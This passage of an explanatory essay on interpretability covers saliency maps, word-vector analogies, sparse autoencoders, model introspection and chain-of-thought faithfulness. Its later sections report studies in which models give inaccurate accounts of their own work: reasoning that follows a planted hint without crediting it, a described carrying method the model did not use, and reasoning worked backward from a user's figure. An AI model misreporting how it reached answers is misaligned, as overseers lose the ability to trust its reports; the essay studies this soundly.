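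A teacher could say that convolutional networks usually detect edges first, that some later units respond to curves or recognisable parts, and that the final answer may depend on any clue that helped classify the training images. This is less tidy than the usual explanation, but it prepares students for a network that recognises cows by the grass they stand on.

### What a heat map measures

Heat maps are meant to explain a single answer. They colour the parts of a photograph that supposedly led the network to it, and people often describe them as showing "what the model looked at". A network computes something from every pixel, so the phrase needs translating into a measurement. The simplest version is the gradient map, which gives pixel *i* the value

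map(*i*) = ∂*S* / ∂*x*ᵢ

Here *S* is the network's score for an answer such as "bird", and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*. The map's value at that pixel is the slope of the score when only that pixel changes slightly. If the score were 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, the map would be 3 at the first pixel and 0.5 at the second. In a deep network, the slopes differ from one photograph to the next.

A slope describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the score rises as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5 and then stays level. If the pixel's brightness is 0.8, its slope is zero, although turning it black would lower the score. A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a blank image, gradually brightening it into the photograph, and averaging the slopes along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average slope by its total change in brightness.

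In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and redrew the maps. This applies the randomised control described earlier to pictures. If a map is faithful, it should change a great deal.

The plain gradient map changed, and so did the map from Grad-CAM, a popular method that works from the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only the positive slopes as it works backwards through the layers, hardly changed. A later correction withdrew the claim that these maps never change, since randomising the lowest layers distorts them. They are still insensitive to the higher layers. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible long after the numbers behind it had changed,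 because the method multiplies by the photograph's brightness.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left no relation between images and labels to learn. Some of the maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image, as does an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no network. A heat map that shows the outline of a bird may therefore only be tracing the edges in the photograph, though a viewer could easily conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

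This also weakens some of the original evidence that some layers find parts. Guided Backpropagation builds on Zeiler and Fergus's method. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues suggesting that both methods partly reconstruct the input image. If so, a picture of a dog's face may reflect the original photograph as much as what the unit detects.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute how Adebayo and colleagues evaluated the maps, but researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of heat map, finds that the maps change when the weights do, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result doesn't justify that conclusion, because a map has to depend on the weights to be faithful but can depend on them and still be wrong.

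### The same heat map for different networks

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general limit on methods that are "complete" and "linear", including Integrated Gradients and the widely used SHAP. In a complete method, the features' shares add up exactly to the difference between the network's output for this input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image. In a linear method, each feature gets the same share as it would on its own whenever the features don't interact.

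These sound like sensible requirements, but they tie each share to the distant baseline, while people usually want to know what would happen if the feature changed a little. An invented example with one pixel shows the problem. The baseline brightness is 0, the actual brightness is 0.8, and the three networks score the pixel differently:

| How the score changes as the pixel brightens | Score at 0.8 | Pixel's share | Effect of slightly more brightness |
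|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 0.5, then stays level | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Stays at 0 until brightness 0.7, then rises steeply | 0.5 | 0.5 | Score rises |
| Rises to 1 at brightness 0.5, then falls | 0.5 | 0.5 | Score falls |

All three scores start at 0, so completeness forces the share to be 0.5 in each case. Someone who sees only the share cannot tell which network they have. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any share and any behaviour near the actual input, provided the networks considered are flexible enough, as most neural networks are. Without further assumptions, inferring the effect of changing the feature from the share alone is therefore not guaranteed to be better than guessing at random.

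The theorem does not cover heat maps made with the plain gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the theorem too broadly, as a result about all attribution methods.

They also ran experiments, since the methods might work better on real networks than in the worst case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. However, the image test treated single pixels as features, and heat maps may be more informative about whole regions, which are what a doctor looks at.

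Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking a specific question and answering it by running the network many times. If a hospital suspects that its network diagnoses disease from a watermark on the X-rays, staff can alter the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes.

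## "Concepts are directions that can be added and subtracted"

Another common explanation holds that networks represent each concept as a direction in a space of numbers, and that they can add and subtract concepts. It is more ambitious than a heat map because it tries to explain how networks represent meaning in general, rather than one answer. The usual example is "king − man + woman = queen", which became famous after *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that the result is very close to "queen". Researchers first made the claim about lists of numbers that represent single words, and later extended it to the activations of chatbots, where the evidence is different.

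### Words as lists of numbers

A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from text. In one method introduced by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the program takes each word in a large body of text, predicts the words around it, and adjusts the vectors to improve its predictions. Words that appear near similar words, such as "cat" and "dog", end up with similar vectors.

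Programs usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …) / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", the program computes king − man + woman, then finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. If the step from "man" to "woman" represents a change of gender, taking the same step from "king" should lead to "queen".

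### The rule that excludes "king"

Real word vectors are too long to check by hand, so this example uses invented ones with two numbers each. If king is (5, 1), man is (1, 1) and woman is (1, 2), then king − man + woman is (5 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 2), or (5, 2).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 1) | 0.98 |
| queen | (4, 3.5) | 0.94 |
| man | (1, 1) | 0.92 |
| woman | (1, 2) | 0.75 |

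The word whose vector is nearest to king − man + woman is "king". The program returns "queen" only because an extra rule excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. Popular accounts usually leave this rule out, and Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues mention it in parentheses.

The rule is sensible for a puzzle, since a person wouldn't answer "king" either, but it makes a right answer much weaker evidence that the vectors contain a consistent step for gender. In the invented example, the step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 1) and the step from "king" to "queen" is (−1, 2.5), yet the program still gets the question right. It would get it right even without the arithmetic, because "queen" is the closest of the other three words to "king".

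### How much the arithmetic contributes

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016), Linzen tested this on real vectors and 14 kinds of analogy, such as capitals, plurals, and male and female words. Without the rule, the program returned the word it had started from, like "king", 93% of the time.

With the rule, the program got about 60% right on one set of vectors. Choosing the nearest neighbour of the starting word got about 24%, so the arithmetic helped, but how much depended on the kind of question. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and taking the step in the wrong direction still scored 45%. If the steps are consistent, reversing the questions should make no difference, but accuracy fell from 90% for naming the country of a well-known capital to 53% for naming the capital of the country.

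Rogers, Drozd and Li also found irregular steps in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (2017). They took the step from a verb to its "re-" form, as in "tell" and "retell", and added it to "marry". Only one of the ten pairs in their table, "apply" and "reapply", led to "remarry". Others led to "fiancée", "eloped" or "marrying". Across 98,000 questions, the method did best when the right answer was already close to the starting word. The rule against answering with a word from the question also made some questions impossible, such as "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer is "white" again.

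These failures don't prove that the vectors lack the information. Rogers and colleagues got much better results with a method that learns from many examples of a relation instead of a single pair. The step from "France" to "London" might resemble the step from "China" to "Ottawa" because both go from a country to a capital, but that wouldn't tell a program which capital belongs to which country. The usual test mixes up this broad regularity with the specific match between a country and its capital. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured the two separately and concluded that the test is flawed but that several popular sets of vectors do contain regularities. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, found that the arithmetic matches human judgments about some relations better than others.

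### "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse"

The missing rule mattered outside research because analogies became a popular way to show that AI is sexist. The 2016 paper *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* takes its title from the best-known example.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran such questions on widely used vectors from Google with and without the rule:

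| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to… | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to… | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to… | homemaker | computer programmer |

The unbiased answer to the first question is presumably "doctor", but the rule prevented the program from giving it. Readers who didn't know about the rule would think that the program could have answered "doctor" but didn't.

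The last column doesn't show that the vectors are fair. Without the rule, the method usually returns one of the words in the question, whatever the question is about, and its accuracy on ordinary analogies fell from 74% to 21%. The method is a poor test of bias with or without the rule. Nissim and colleagues say that word vectors do contain human biases, and that other methods detect them better.

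People also chose which questions to ask and which answers to report. Manzini and colleagues reported the racist analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of bias, but they had accidentally entered the question backwards. Their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake in later versions of their paper, but they had found apparent support for their expectation in the results of the opposite question.

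### More concepts than units

A chatbot also begins with a vector for each token, but its layers then compute activations that depend on the surrounding text. The word "bank" can therefore produce different activations in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Many researchers think these activations are sums of directions, each standing for one property of the input.

A single unit in a language model may respond to more than one property. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats and pieces of computer code. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

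Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three properties of a text: that it is in French, that it is about baseball, and that it is about tax. It can space three directions evenly around a circle:

- French: (1, 0)
- baseball: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tax: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads how strongly a property is present by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that property's direction and adding the products. An English text about baseball produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87), which give readings of −0.5 for French, 1 for baseball and −0.5 for tax. Replacing negative readings with zero leaves only baseball, which is correct. For a French text about baseball, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87). The two properties interfere with each other, so the readings for French and baseball are both 0.5 instead of 1.

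Superposition therefore works best for properties that seldom occur together. It also makes single units hard to interpret, because the first unit's activation changes with all three unrelated properties. A layer with thousands of units has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles, so each pair interferes only a little. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the resulting network as a compressed version of a larger one in which every unit has one meaning.

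Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce this arrangement. They gave small networks five properties of varying importance to represent with two numbers. The networks represented only the two most important properties when the properties were usually present, but fitted in more when they were rare.

This shows that superposition can happen, and it plausibly happens in large models too. But a unit that responds to several things doesn't prove superposition, because units in a network with random weights can do the same.

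### Sparse autoencoders and the Golden Gate Bridge

If properties are directions spread over many units, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts. If *x* is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

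Each *d* is a direction that stays fixed after training, and each *z* is the strength of that direction for the current input. Training reduces the score

(squared error of the approximation) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The second term penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A typical autoencoder for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 directions for a list of 2,304 activations, and uses perhaps 160 directions at a time. The directions are features, like those in Anthropic's attribution graphs, and researchers again label them by the texts that activate them most, sometimes with a language model's help.

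In May 2024 Anthropic published the most famous demonstration of such a feature. Templeton and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models, and found a feature that was active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for mentions of it in several languages. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, which mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject.

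This intervention is much better evidence than a label alone, because the researchers used the label to correctly predict what would happen. No one would expect an arbitrary direction to produce the predicted result.

But the researchers set the feature far above the strengths it reaches on ordinary text, and the effect of such a large push may differ from what the model normally does with the feature. Other features might also carry information about the bridge. Success with one feature also doesn't show how many of the millions of others are labeled correctly. And because the researchers did the adding, the demonstration didn't show that Claude itself works out its answers by adding and subtracting concepts.

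Nor does steering of this kind require an autoencoder. Maar and colleagues steered models between rhymes using only a difference between two averages.

### A unit for song titles, or for dates

Labels based on the most activating texts can be misleading even when the pattern is obvious. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the last layer of BERT. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

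Any one of these collections would have suggested a neat but wrong label. The units that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections. Directions chosen at random produced convincing patterns about as often as the units did, over 80% of the time. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences, so people's tendency to see patterns in anything does not explain most of these results.

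BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along *any* direction therefore tend to be close together and to have something in common. This is why a direction can appear to have one meaning in sentences from Quora and another in sentences from Wikipedia.

Researchers can reduce this risk by testing labels on varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units tied to a particular next token are less vulnerable because their examples come from several kinds of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions along which the frequency of a word such as "quick" changed steadily, so they don't rule out that directions can have meanings.

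### Features in networks that learned nothing

Researchers designed sparse autoencoders to produce cleaner features than single units do. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the dead salmon test on them. They trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then wrote a label for each feature and tried to use the label to identify where in a text the feature was active. Researchers count a feature as interpretable if the model can do this reliably.

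In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. This may be because random layers preserve much of the structure already in the text, as they did in BERT. For example, a feature active only for the word "Tuesday" is easy to label even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

The features did differ in a way the scores did not capture. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, even in later layers. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders can find things a network learned in training, but they object to treating a high score as proof of this.

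Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained language model and made part of the *autoencoder* random. In one version the directions were random and fixed, and training could change only when each one was active. In another, the directions could move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. The partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

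| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Labels predict where features are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A few features identify a known concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing features makes a targeted edit | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most because people usually defend a feature's label by showing that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour as predicted. This worked for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But if partly random features are equally good for editing, a successful edit shows only that the feature can be used to control the model's behaviour, not that the autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

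Training may still have made some of these partly random directions useful. A direction can move 37 degrees from its random start and have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful target, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made by adding up known directions, so they could check the results against the true directions, which nobody can do for a real model. In the more realistic version of the test, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The best design recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the directions they were made from.

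### Looking for harmful requests

Imperfect features might still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They made the task hard by adding jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safety training. They also turned harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They tested each detector on kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data.

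A single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the activations, was almost perfect on both. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

This result counted against the autoencoders but not against the idea that concepts are directions, because the weights of a linear probe are a direction. The probe's success suggests that one can read harmful intent from the activations along a single direction, although it doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

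Sam Marks, who also works on interpretability, replied that the test was unfair. A probe trained on labelled examples is already well suited to detection, so even an autoencoder that broke the activations down perfectly into concepts people understand might not produce better detectors. Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody has the right labelled examples. In one such case, a program that guessed people's professions from their biographies relied partly on gender. Marks and colleagues used features to remove the influence of gender without examples that separated it from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

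Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods on several tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they had found a strong alternative. Smith and colleagues, however, found their own autoencoders useful for spotting flaws in a dataset, such as harmful and harmless prompts that differed in their punctuation. They still argue that a real breakthrough should have produced more successes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists another known problem: features can change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

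In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points to Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model can detect that it is being tested. In that research, steering the model by adding a simple direction to its activations worked better than more complex methods. Nanda's team now prefers problems where it can check whether a method helps, and no longer aims to explain a whole model.

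### Days of the week

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week lie in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and so do the months. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

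A circle suits this task because the week repeats. Each day is a step of about 51 degrees, so three steps from Saturday lead to Tuesday, whereas on a straight line from Monday to Sunday they would go past the end.

These steps are rotations, so adding vectors gives the wrong answer. Suppose the days are evenly spaced and a program tries to solve "Monday is to Tuesday as Thursday is to what?" the same way as the king and queen question. It computes Thursday − Monday + Tuesday, and the result is closest to Thursday, not Friday. If the program follows the usual rule and excludes the three days in the question, it answers Wednesday. The addition fails because Monday to Tuesday and Thursday to Friday are on different sides of the circle, so the two steps point in almost opposite directions.

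Sparse autoencoders tend to hide this structure. Describing the circle with two directions would mean using both for almost every day, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so an autoencoder is likely to learn many separate features, each for a small part of the circle. These features would have correct labels, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", but the labels wouldn't show the arrangement that lets the model count days. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping features with similar directions and looking at each group as a whole.

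The circles are still "linear" in one sense, since each lies in a flat space of a few dimensions. The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters in a line is similar but lies in more dimensions. So the popular explanation needs two changes. First, networks often represent a property as a single direction, but sometimes they need several, and the shape that the property's values form in that space can matter. Second, people can change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, but this doesn't mean that the model reaches its own answers by adding and subtracting concepts.

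## "The model can tell us how it reached its answer"

Tracing features and circuits takes expertise and access to a model's activations. Most people have neither, so they ask the chatbot how it reached its answer. It will describe how it added two numbers or why it recommended one mortgage over another. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Users tend to take both the explanations and the written reasoning as reports of what the model did.

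If a user asks the model to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation can't have helped produce that answer. Reasoning written before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, can help, because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. But the answer may also depend on things the model never wrote down, and some of the written reasoning may not affect the answer.

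Training would make both kinds of text plausible whether or not they were faithful. Pretraining text contains many explanations of how people solved problems, and a model that predicts this text well has learned what such explanations look like. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer for the public, compares a model's written reasoning to what a tutor might say to a student. But tutors describe how people solve problems, not what happens in the layers of a network.

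Post-training doesn't ensure that a model's explanations match how it reached its answers. Human raters can reward an explanation for being clear and convincing, but they can't see the model's activations, so they can't tell whether the explanation is accurate. When a program checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, training reinforces whatever written reasoning came before the right answers, even if it leaves out much of what the model did. A plausible explanation may still be true, since a model might happen to add the way textbooks teach, but confirming this requires other evidence.

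### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used their attribution graphs to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other path found the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which also helped the model date a volume of *Polymer*, activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

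The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and anyone could use it to check the answer, but the graph shows a different one. The model does seem to have memorised the sum of 6 and 9.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. Training kept weights that gave correct sums and weights that imitated people's explanations of sums, but nothing required those explanations to match the model's own method. Because the graphs are incomplete, they are stronger evidence that the two paths exist than that the model does no carrying. A single example also can't show how often models misdescribe their methods.

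### Explanations and "exoplanations"

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's account of how it reached an answer should not be called an explanation. When a user asks for one, the model runs again and predicts more text, as it did for the answer, so the new text is no more authoritative than the old. Sarkar proposes the word "exoplanation" instead, because the account comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe.

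The mistake can have serious consequences. In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

Sarkar proposes that a chatbot asked for an explanation should say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Those arguments can be useful even if they don't describe how the model works. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula mostly wants to know what the formula does, and can test the chatbot's explanation against the formula itself. Similarly, the school method of adding 36 and 59 justifies Claude's answer well, though it doesn't accurately describe how Claude found it.

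Sarkar's argument assumes that the model can't draw on its earlier computation when it explains its answer. This assumption is too strong for today's language models, which can retrieve what they computed at earlier tokens, as they do with a planned rhyme. Some of what a model computed while answering is therefore still available while it explains, and experiments can test whether it uses any of this.

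### Asking a model about its own activations

A fair test needs a fact about the model that the researchers know but the model couldn't guess from its general knowledge. In 2025 Jack Lindsey created such facts by altering Claude's activations. He recorded the activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and turned them into a direction. He then told Claude that he might plant a thought in it, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

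With the direction for capital letters, the model reported a thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything related to the concept, so it can't have inferred the concept from its own text. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time even at the most favourable settings, but they hardly ever reported a thought when there was none.

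Another of Lindsey's experiments shows the same ability failing. He put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the matching concept to the activations from before the word, the model was more likely to say that it had intended the word and to give a reason. So it seems to have used its earlier activations, which Sarkar argues it cannot do, and then made up a reason to fit them.

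In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues used ordinary training instead of planted thoughts. They trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats according to random preferences, for example about how much natural light matters compared with quiet surroundings. The models could then report these preferences fairly accurately, though nobody had told them what they were. Because the preferences were random, the models could not have done this from general knowledge of what people want in a flat alone. Training the models to report some preferences also made them better at reporting others.

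The same year, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no sign that models have special access to their own probabilities. They asked 21 open models questions about language, such as which of two sentences was grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. If a model had special access, its replies should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a similar model.

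In 2026 Lederman and Mahowald repeated the planted-thought experiment on large open models. Some of the apparent introspection turned out to be inference from how odd the prompt seemed. The models also had some direct access to their own states, and could detect that something was unusual but not reliably identify what it was. When they guessed, they favoured common, concrete words such as "apple".

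These experiments are good evidence that a model can sometimes report something about itself. But noticing a planted concept or reporting a preference is far easier than recounting the steps of a calculation, and none of the experiments gives a user reason to believe a chatbot that says it added two numbers by carrying the 1.

People also misreport the causes of what they do. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that its position had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories that an onlooker could supply just as well. Fluent reasons are therefore weak evidence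 of what caused an answer, whether they come from a person or a model, though this doesn't show that people and models produce them in the same way.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested written reasoning in a similar way. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a series of example multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always in the same position, followed by a new question. The models often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their reasoning then argued for the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

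Those models had not been trained to reason at length. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question twice, once as it stood and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they took the hint to have influenced it and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged this. The measure is

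acknowledgment rate = (switches where the reasoning credits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet credited the hint in 25% of cases overall, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that didn't credit the hint was longer on average than reasoning that did, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained little of the difference. The type of hint mattered a great deal. So did the method of scoring, as the rates for all 12 models together show:

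| Hint | Scored by Claude Sonnet 4 | Scored by keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden labels beside the question give the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

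The keyword method counted any reasoning that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes" as an acknowledgment of the hint, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model may well write that a professor favours C and then argue for C on chemical grounds, as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. Whether that counts as an acknowledgment depends on the standard, and the choice of standard changes the result for this hint by 43 percentage points.

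Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the company serving the model may have updated it. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how honest a model's reasoning is. Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. A model that is inconsistent in its answers will sometimes give the hinted one by chance, and the test then counts its reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning an influence that didn't exist.

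Users often see less of a model's output than these tests examined. Young searched for keywords in both the reasoning and the final answer, and found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they know. A more ordinary explanation is that post-training teaches them to keep answers short. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

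Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also found that models systematically underreport hints, in more than 9,000 test cases. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined contradictory pairs of ordinary yes-or-no questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" If a model answers "yes" to both and gives a different argument each time, the arguments probably didn't decide the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

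### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model. They also require the reasoning to be sound, to affect the answer, and to include everything important that affected it. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did so.

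Their main argument is that the models are built in a way that lets them work on a problem along several paths at once, as Claude did with 36 + 59, whereas a text has to present one step after another. The text therefore tends to describe one path and omit the rest. Sometimes the omission is visible, as in their example of a model that wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment. The 13 must have come from some computation that the text leaves out.

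They recommend changing a step in the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144 and the model still answers 12, it didn't need that step. But it may have used the step when it was there, just as the network with two interchangeable units used both.

In a few cases, Lindsey and colleagues could directly compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with the mechanism that produced its answer. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as it had written. However, the model can't directly compute the cosine of 23,423. When a user asked for five times this cosine and mentioned having got 4, the model worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and then multiplied by 5 to get 4. Changing the user's figure changed the result to match,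 whereas a wrong suggestion in the square-root problem made no difference.

So the same model can write faithful reasoning for one problem and made-up reasoning for another that looks similar. The researchers already suspected what they would find in these cases, and their graphs don't show why the model used the user's figure.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Leaving something out is different from describing something that didn't happen. If a hint leads a model to reconsider an option, and the model then works through that option as it says it does, its stated reasoning is incomplete but the steps in it are real. The invented cosine is worse, because the stated step never took place. Tests that check only whether the reasoning mentions the hint don't distinguish the two cases.

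How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the view that a doctor can use a model's textbook argument to check a diagnosis even if the model reached the diagnosis by matching similar cases. The argument is then useful as a justification. But it won't help a hospital find out whether the model gives different diagnoses to men and women with the same symptoms, because written reasoning tends to omit that kind of influence.

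### When the model needs to write things down

A model can follow the hint "The answer is C" without writing any steps, so it can easily use the hint without mentioning it. Suppose the hint instead gives the position of the right answer as the remainder when 48,317 × 29 is divided by 5. The remainder is 3, which means the third option, C, but a model that can't do this calculation in its layers has to write it out, where a reader can see it.

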